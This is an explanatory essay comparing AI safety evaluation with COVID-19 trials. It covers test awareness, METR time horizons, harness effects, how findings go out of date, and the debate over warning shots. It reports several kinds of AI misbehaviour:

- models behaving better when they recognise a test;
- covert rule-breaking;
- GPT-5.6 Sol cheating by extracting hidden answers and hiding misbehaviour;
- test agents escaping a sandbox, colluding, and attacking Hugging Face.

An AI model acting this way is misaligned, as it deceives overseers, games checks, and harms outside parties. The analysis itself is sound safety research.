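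The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was also harder, because they could not study at home, ask an expert or continue after eight weeks. These differences affect the success rate in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which of them would change how much AI helps.

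The trial also measured a surrogate outcome, success at harmless tasks by paid volunteers who had no wish to hurt anyone. This is several steps closer to the feared harm than a score on a virology quiz, but estimating the risk of that harm from it still requires judgment.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, paid for part of the study, and staff from several of those companies helped design and run it. The forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design. The registered plan, blinded assessment and public analysis code also left a sponsor much less room to influence the result than a typical system card does.

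Trials of misuse are still worth pursuing despite these limits. Researchers have already run randomised studies of AI in teaching, programming and political persuasion. For biology, the main obstacles are money, time and choosing a safe substitute task.

### When the model is the patient

The laboratory trial tested AI's effect on people, much as a drug trial tests a drug's effect on patients. If the concern is that a model will act against its instructions, the test subject is the model, and most of what made RECOVERY informative is missing.

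AI safety research lacks the large population of independent cases that a clinical trial can draw on. A developer can run one model 10,000 times, but every run uses the same weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. If training left a flaw in those weights, every run shares it. This is closer to examining one patient 10,000 times than to examining 10,000 patients. Testing every leading model would help only a little, because they come from a few companies that use similar methods and data.

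One advantage of experimenting on copies of a model is that a researcher can put the same model in the same situation twice and change a single detail. No patient can both take a drug and not take it at the same time, so an experiment on what makes a model misbehave can isolate the cause more clearly than a clinical trial can.

Researchers can't ethically stage the harm itself, for example by giving a model control of a real power station to find out whether it would cause a blackout. Instead, they build an imitation with an invented company, invented emails and a harmless target. Removing more of the danger may give the model more clues that the situation isn't real. Some failures may also be too rare to appear in any test of practical size.

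Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In an international review of AI safety research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, in more than 180 test environments. After they trained OpenAI's models to avoid such actions, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

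However, the models often wrote in their chain of thought that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and the improvement in ordinary use could be smaller.

Anthropic reported the same problem in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure is a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some settings.

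METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its findings in June. METR observed that the model's reasoning showed substantial awareness of its situation, including about the test environment.

This is worse than having too few participants, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but it recognises four out of five tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour in 2% of tests, and running ten times as many would only give them a more precise estimate of 2%. A larger sample would have fixed the main weakness of the laboratory trial, but it can't fix this. RECOVERY didn't have this problem because it measured deaths, which patients couldn't prevent by knowing they were in a trial.

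Evaluation awareness also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to make another copy of itself hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. But METR could become more concerned if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

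This is reasonable, but it means officials may not know whether a clean result comes from a safer model or from one that hides its faults better. METR thinks a normal pre-release test can't distinguish the two and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. It also credits OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought, because a model penalised in training for revealing bad intentions may simply stop revealing them.

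### Three scores for one model

Measuring a model's skill can also involve judgments that counting deaths does not. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent may need much less time.

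To estimate a model's time horizon, METR first times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need for the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time horizon is also a surrogate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, lists external validity (how well the results carry over to other settings) among its limitations. In a later note, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. It adds that the margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models.

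For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on how METR scored cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the problem. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. METR reported three estimates:

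| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of work to almost seven 40-hour weeks. They vary so much partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so scoring a few tasks differently can change the estimate a lot.

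Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts could inflate the score by removing likely failures, since a model may cheat most on tasks it can't solve. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

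Clinical researchers face a similar choice when people drop out. Hong and colleagues counted everyone who left early or missed too many sessions as failing to complete the trial's tasks. Under that rule, AI's benefit in cell culture just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended regularly, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference. The researchers had chosen their primary analysis in advance, so readers know which result to give more weight.

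METR also had a standard rule, but it doesn't regard even the 11.3-hour figure as a robust measurement. Setting a rule in advance stops testers from choosing the result they prefer, but it can't make up for a shortage of long tasks or show what the model would have done without cheating. RECOVERY's organisers had little need for such rules because they knew the main outcome for 99.9% of their patients.

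METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

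## Does a finding about one AI model hold for the next?

METR published its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September OpenAI had begun releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. An official who had followed METR's reasoning about cheating then had to decide how much of it applied to the new model. The virus that causes COVID-19 changed too, which is one reply to critics of the pandemic comparison who argue that COVID-19 research did not go out of date like this.

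### The virus changed while the vaccine stayed the same

The 95% efficacy figure for Pfizer's vaccine came from a trial that reported in November 2020. Delta displaced earlier variants in most countries during 2021, and Omicron displaced Delta around the end of the year. People were still getting the same vaccine, but the trial could not have measured how well it worked against these later variants.

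Health agencies filled the gap by repeatedly measuring the vaccine's effect. British researchers compared vaccination rates among people with symptoms who tested positive and those who tested negative. Suppose 50% of the positives and 80% of the negatives are vaccinated. The odds of being vaccinated are then 1 to 1 among the positives and 4 to 1 among the negatives. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.25, so the vaccine prevents about 75% of illness. Researchers could repeat this calculation within weeks of a new variant arriving. They found much weaker protection against symptomatic illness with Omicron than with Delta, though protection against severe illness held up better.

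Some findings about treatments outlasted others. Dexamethasone dampens the patient's immune reaction, and doctors went on using it through the later variants. In June 2021 the same RECOVERY trial reported that a pair of laboratory-made antibodies, casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths among patients who had not yet made antibodies of their own. Those drugs attach to a part of the virus that was different in Omicron, and in January 2022 the FDA effectively stopped their use. Both results were sound when RECOVERY published them, but only dexamethasone acts on something that stayed the same from one variant to the next.

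The pandemic kept changing too, so the critics' better objection is about who controls the change. Pfizer did not choose the variants, and public agencies with no vaccine to sell measured their effect. An AI developer decides when to replace its own product and writes the first report on the replacement.

In 2022, vaccine makers altered their COVID-19 vaccines to match Omicron. The FDA authorised the new versions without another large trial that counted infections, relying largely on antibody levels and the original vaccines' record. AI evaluators can rarely rely on earlier results in this way, because hardly anyone has measured how test scores relate to harm.

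The one advantage of the developer's control is that the company can test a new model, or let others test it, before releasing it, whereas Omicron was already spreading when scientists identified it.

### How evidence about a model goes out of date

The simplest way for a finding to go out of date is for a newer model to arrive. METR warns on its time horizon page that, because its capacity is limited, it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model. Most public tests also concern models the public can use. METR's investigation at Anthropic covered three internal models that were better than anything released, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. For an official worried about what happens inside the company, public test results are therefore more out of date than the release dates suggest.

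A finding about a model can also go out of date even though the model's name stays the same. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, AISI tested it on cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The model never completed the other range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems used to run industrial equipment.

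AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. That version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

With only ten attempts, a gap this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result matters more, because an official who had read only the first post might have concluded that the model could not carry out the attack. AISI had warned against reading too much into the failure, since the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range and the test therefore did not measure what it could do in the industrial part.

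Two versions of Mythos Preview confused public comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some people judged to be about as good. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because of an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the April version given to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access programme. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. A test result is therefore hard to use unless the report identifies the exact version, and an official still has to check whether customers have that version.

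Changing the harness can change a model's measured ability even if the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. Astra's best scores in the two harnesses came from different effort settings, but the gap was nearly as wide at maximum effort in both, with 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra still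 scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard score.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later also suggested this effect.

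The score an official should use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how a model performs with the memory features its developer built. An official worried about misuse should care more about the Provider Adapter score, since a criminal will use whichever setup works best.

News reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own coverage did this. On the Standard harness, which produced GPT-5.6 Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high.

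Harness effects are often much smaller than this. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a widely used system. It ran five models on the same tasks in both, and only two, GPT-4o and o3, had significantly different scores. The puzzle games probably depend more on memory than METR's tasks do.

Still, a model can get a better harness or a bigger budget months after its release. Bengio and colleagues observe that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including using more computing power for each answer. On AISI's ranges, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the largest budget AISI tried, 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature,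 particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompting, tools and the other systems they connect to.

A company can also retire the model, and then outsiders can't repeat the test. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, while others needed major changes to METR's software or had never been close to the most capable models. METR ran the new tasks on OpenAI's o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 before those models became unavailable, though only with its old software.

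When METR repeated its measurements, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. It kept the old estimates, with any errors they contain, for models it could not run again. A company that has kept a retired model's weights could let outside researchers use them, but that depends on the company's willingness.

### A simple measure of ageing

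How much a delay matters depends on how fast the models improve. Suppose capability doubles every D months, and officials see a result L months after the test. Capability at the frontier, meaning among the best models available, has by then grown by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

If the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5) over a six-month delay, which is about as long as peer review takes in the life sciences, and by a factor of 4 (2²) over eight months. So if the best models could handle one-hour tasks when researchers ran the test, the best models can handle four-hour tasks by the time the result reaches an official eight months later. A system card is published with the model, so its delay, L, is close to zero, which is a good reason to read it despite the company's stake in what it reports.

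Published doubling times range from about three to eight months. All of those below are based on time horizons. AISI calculated the four-month figure from METR's results, and it would be 4.2 months if Mythos Preview were excluded.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in 6 months | In 8 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
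| 196.5 days (6.5 months) | METR, mainly software tasks, since 2019 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | AISI from METR's data, since late 2024 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 88.6 days (2.9 months) | METR, mainly software tasks, since 2024 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 17 |

The estimates differ partly because progress has sped up and partly because of how researchers measure it. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's old tasks and 131 days with the revised set. AISI checked its estimate of 4.7 months by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

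METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago. If the same speedup applied to time horizons, their doubling time would halve, and they would grow by a factor of 8 during a six-month delay instead of 2.8.

The formula describes the frontier but is much less useful for a single model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap of about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described the capabilities relevant to AI research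 as getting harder to measure.

Other critics, such as Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, object that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on them. The second objection matters less for the doubling time than for the time horizons. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as typical experts, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That is possible, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

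The complaint about contrived tasks is harder to dismiss. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and improving more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

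Rough curves through those figures, of the kind METR fits, put the 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, not far from that of the benchmarks. On the same curves, the 80% time horizon hardly changes, rising from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond them, but the pattern fits Naam's claim, which is about the 80% level. How fast progress looks may depend on how reliable the work has to be.

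Performance also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. A single doubling time can't describe research at one company, let alone every AI risk. The published figures cover software and hacking, so they can't be applied to a model's tendency to deceive or its ability to help someone work with a virus. The biology trial found that good test scores translated poorly into laboratory success.

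### What carries over to the next model

The test is often the part of an evaluation that stays useful longest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, and AISI can run a new model through the same tasks soon after getting access to it. Tests also become outdated, but more slowly than results. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, so it is now building harder tests.

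Trends across models also last longer than any single result. AISI's leave-one-out check helps here because a trend that hardly changes when one model is removed should not depend much on the next model to be retired. Relying on such a trend is like relying on a body of research instead of a single preprint. Results from AISI's hacking tasks and METR's broader software tasks agree, which adds some support, although the two groups test many of the same models and both use estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

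Some findings show only that a thing can happen. Once one model has attacked a simulated company network from start to finish without help, we know that current AI can carry out such an attack, but not whether the next model will do the same or how often it would succeed. Similarly, evidence that one model has hidden its misbehaviour gives testers something specific to look for in later models, even if the rate they find is quite different.

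Capability results also last longer if read as lower bounds. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A better harness or a larger budget can't make that statement false. The lower bound also holds for the frontier as long as someone can use that model or an equally good one. It is only a reasonable guess about any particular successor, because the developer may make that model smaller or train it for other purposes.

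### Why reassurance goes out of date first

A finding that no model can do a task becomes false as soon as one model does it, while a finding that a model can do it stays true of the frontier as later models improve. As of March 2025, no model had completed AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. The first successes came the next month, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would keep needing more moves than people to solve a game, but Astra needed fewer than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

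A small test offers only weak reassurance, even when it is first published. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Any improvement in later models starts from that true rate, which may be higher than the observed 0%.

The ageing formula can be turned round to estimate how long reassurance will last. If capability would have to grow by a factor of M to reach a dangerous level, the time available is:

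D × log₂(M)

Suppose the best models can handle hacking tasks of up to two hours, and officials would be alarmed at 16 hours. M is then 8, which is three doublings, or 12 months at a four-month doubling time. If the result took eight months to publish, officials have four months left. With an eight-month doubling time, they would have 16 months left. The difficult part is choosing the 16-hour threshold, because it requires judging how task length relates to harm.

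Warnings about harm can also go out of date. If defenders repair the flaws that a model can exploit, the model becomes less dangerous, even though it is just as capable. But these repairs take deliberate work by many organisations, and developers will release the next model whether or not anyone has prepared for it.

### Safeguards and tendencies

This reasoning applies only to properties that are rising. Omicron spread faster than Delta but was less likely to cause severe illness, so the virus did not get worse in every respect. AI models likewise become more capable from one generation to the next, but their behavior does not become steadily safer or steadily more dangerous.

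Training can make a tendency stronger or weaker. OpenAI's training against covert actions sharply reduced how often o3 took them, even allowing for the possibility that the model had partly learned to recognise tests. AISI found Mythos 5 several times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Neither result gave officials a reliable trend for predicting how the next model would behave.

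Safeguards can change even faster, because a company can alter the filters around a model without retraining it. It may block a trick for getting past them the day after a researcher reports it, which makes the warning obsolete. A clean test result can also become outdated, because the company may loosen a filter after customers complain about refusals, or someone may find a new trick even if the company changes nothing. Health agencies handled the same uncertainty about Omicron by measuring infection and severe illness separately, and measuring both again for each variant. The equivalent for AI is to test safeguards and tendencies again on every version that people can use, and to repeat the safeguard tests when the filters change.

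## Will a decisive test come before serious harm?

Health agencies could measure how well a vaccine worked against each new variant because people were already catching it. Hospitals counted admissions and deaths every day, which gave researchers a steady supply of data on outcomes.

The same patient outcomes limited how long some mistakes lasted. The FDA's emergency authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, for example, lasted only from March to June 2020. Patients took an ineffective drug in the meantime, but doctors could treat later patients better. Questions about masks and schools, which were harder to test, stayed open for longer.

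Some AI harms arrive in a similar way, one case after another. When criminals use AI for fraud, investigators can learn from the first hundred cases before the thousandth occurs. But the event that would settle whether an AI system will permanently escape human control is the disaster itself, and people might then no longer be able to correct the guidance.

### The argument that there may be no second try

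The best-known version of this argument is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Eliezer Yudkowsky first posted in 2022. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit he co-founded. The list concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five premises:

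1. Some future AI system will be able to kill everyone if it tries.
2. Nobody can safely test how a system behaves once it has that power, because a failed test would be the catastrophe.
3. Developers must therefore train and test weaker systems, and the good behaviour has to carry over to the stronger one.
4. Some faults won't appear in weaker systems, or will return after developers seem to have fixed them.
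5. Developers can't avoid the problem by stopping at weak systems, because someone else will build a strong one.

If all five are true, developers have to succeed with the first system powerful enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists usually do.

He cites AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, to show that AI can go far beyond human ability. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily play itself millions of times, so AlphaZero is weak evidence about how easily a system could overpower governments. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first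 superhuman system.

The premise about testing is much harder to dispute because it is nearly true by definition. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. You could make a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his position. But he would know that the townspeople could still stop him, so you could infer little from his good conduct about what he would do with a real army.

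Good behaviour might carry over to the stronger system anyway. In an online debate about the book, one participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions don't make failure likely unless something about them would cause it. The pessimists reply that the incentive changes as the system gets stronger. A weak system has little reason to turn on its operators because it would lose, but a strong one might win.

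Yudkowsky's estimate of how many faults stay hidden is less convincing. He guesses that one fault, an AI deliberately deceiving its programmers, comes about halfway through the order in which faults appear, so around half of all faults would first appear after it. He has no data on the order, so the estimate mainly reflects not knowing where that fault falls.

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could produce some faults in the laboratory before they would otherwise appear, and study them there. Apollo Research and OpenAI did something like this when they provoked covert actions in their models and trained the models against them. Yudkowsky says the approach would work only if researchers foresaw all the most dangerous faults, managed to produce them, and found solutions that also worked on stronger systems.

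The final premise depends more on politics than on technology. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that once one developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to within two years. An agreement to hold back would only delay this unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. But he and Soares now campaign for governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, so they evidently think political action could make this premise false.

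### Will weaker systems fail first?

The main alternative is that AI will cause many smaller accidents before it could cause human extinction. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an alignment researcher accepts that AI could eventually cause extinction if models ran much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, but doubts that this would happen without a long series of visible failures first.

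The essay argues that there may be no single moment when a safe system becomes a dangerous one, because AI has so far improved quickly but continuously, and different skills have reached human level at different times. Companies also use each generation of models in the real world, first for short coding tasks and later for jobs lasting days or months. If a tendency to act covertly grew from one generation to the next, it would cause accidents along the way. Defenders and safety researchers would be using better AI too.

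The tendency would stay hidden only if every generation of AI concealed its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The author finds this very unlikely and expects that if humanity does fail, it will have "had many shots and missed them all". The lessons might not carry over if much more powerful AI needed a completely different method, but such AI would then probably be further away.

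Critics in the debate replied that even if progress is smooth, developers still move at some point from failures they can learn from to failures they can't survive. They can use each accident to improve their monitoring, but until a system able to take over exists, they can't find out whether the monitoring would catch it.

According to another reply under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, which side is right depends on whether models can reliably hide bad intentions before they are capable of taking over. If they can do so at a capability level well below the one needed to take over, researchers can study only the models that are bad at hiding, and must hope that the results apply to the models that are good at it. The two groups may differ in the ways that matter. If models are still bad at hiding when they become capable of taking over, every generation up to the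 dangerous one will have revealed its faults, as the essay's author expects.

A misaligned model might also act before it was likely to succeed. One participant suggested that a model with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected more powerful models to replace it. A failed attempt would give people a clear warning. But if successive generations shared a goal, an early model could leave the attempt to a later one.

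The dispute therefore depends less on the speed of progress than on whether a model would hide its aims until it could act on them. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Models have become better at recognising tests, which concealment would require. But GPT-5.6 Sol hid its cheating badly, so at least some current faults are visible.

Developers may be able to see a fault without being able to remove it. One critic of the essay wanted developers to stop models from deleting people's code and lying in their chain of thought before building more advanced ones. This is reasonable, because a method that leaves some failures in easy cases gives little confidence about hard ones. Another participant warned that trying to drive failure rates to zero is also risky, since a falling rate will look like progress even if the tests miss the most serious fault.

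### Warnings that nobody acts on

Institutions might also get plenty of warning from weaker systems and not respond. AI safety researchers debated this in 2020, with the pandemic as their example. Gradual AI progress should help because it gives people time to learn from earlier problems, notice warning signs and agree that the danger is serious. Governments had all of these opportunities with COVID-19, and many wasted them.

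Health agencies learned a lot about coronaviruses from the 2003 SARS epidemic, but COVID-19 also spread through people without symptoms, so some of those lessons didn't apply. Western governments had at least a month's notice while the virus was spreading in China, but most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, some commentators were still saying the disease was no worse than flu.

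There are good reasons to expect a better response to AI. Many governments took about two months to act on COVID-19. That was far too slow for a virus whose cases doubled within days, but it might be fast enough for a problem that builds up over years. Developers can also fix a model before they release it. And if misbehaviour has much the same causes in weak and stronger models, solutions found for the weak ones may also work for the stronger ones.

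But many of the failures of 2020 had nothing to do with novelty. Governments delayed lockdowns after simple arithmetic had shown where case numbers were heading, and American regulators held up new tests for the virus. More time doesn't help if officials spend it waiting for everyone to agree.

Governments improved with practice. They generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, although some imposed travel bans when the variant was already spreading at home. Small AI accidents might likewise prepare officials for slightly larger accidents of the same kind, but less well for a new kind.

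Yudkowsky and Soares also use the pandemic in *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to their book. Some biologists had warned for years about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that in August 2025 this research was continuing with few restrictions worldwide, and that the subject had become so political that action might be harder than before the pandemic. Even a small chance that a laboratory accident had killed millions would seem reason enough to end the riskiest experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether such an accident happened.

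This is only one policy, and governments responded vigorously to the pandemic in other ways. A second point in the supplement is more relevant to AI. Any accident that people survive will probably involve a fairly weak system, so companies can argue that we can learn little from it about stronger ones. They may even argue that the remedy is a more capable model that makes fewer mistakes. Officials will find these arguments hard to resist if they have not decided in advance what counts as a serious warning.

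### What thousands of clean tests can rule out

If a dangerous behaviour can appear in a test at all, a developer can look for it many times. Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent test runs without a failure. If the chance of failure on each run is p, the chance of getting no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

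(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day in comparable ways, that record is compatible with up to 300 failures a day.

| Test runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
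| 10,000 | about 0.03% | up to 300 |
| 1 million | about 0.0003% | up to 3 |
| 3 million | about 0.0001% | up to 1 |

These figures are upper bounds, so the true failure rate could be zero. How much they matter depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A company could tolerate 300 rude answers a day, but if one failure could cause irreversible harm, even 3 million runs without a failure would not be enough evidence of safety.

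Vaccine trials could also miss rare harms. Roughly 20,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its main trial, so a side effect that none of them suffered could still have affected up to about 1 person in 7,000. Health agencies identified rare cases of heart inflammation only after millions of people had been vaccinated. They could then adjust their advice, because each case harmed one person and left time to prevent others.

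The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. If the model recognised 8,000 of the 10,000 runs as tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 2,000 would be informative. The upper bound would rise to about 15 in 10,000, or 1,500 failures a day.

Independence between runs is just as important, because the formula treats each run as separate from the others, like a patient in the RECOVERY trial. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke this assumption by finding a way to communicate with each other.

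### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an unreleased research model, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

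The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks with no solution. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, though some refused.

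This is a record of real harm to an outside organisation rather than a test score. It confirms that current agents can get past a developer's technical barriers, cooperate without permission and attack a third party when nobody has told them to.

But it doesn't provide a failure rate. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, but those on the message board influenced one another. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. The 700 attackers are therefore closer to a single event than to 700 separate failures. Even a very large number of clean runs with isolated agents would be weak evidence of how agents behave once they find each other.

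The incident fits the view that weaker systems will fail first. The model was far from able to overpower humanity, its failure became public within days, and OpenAI and others learned from it.

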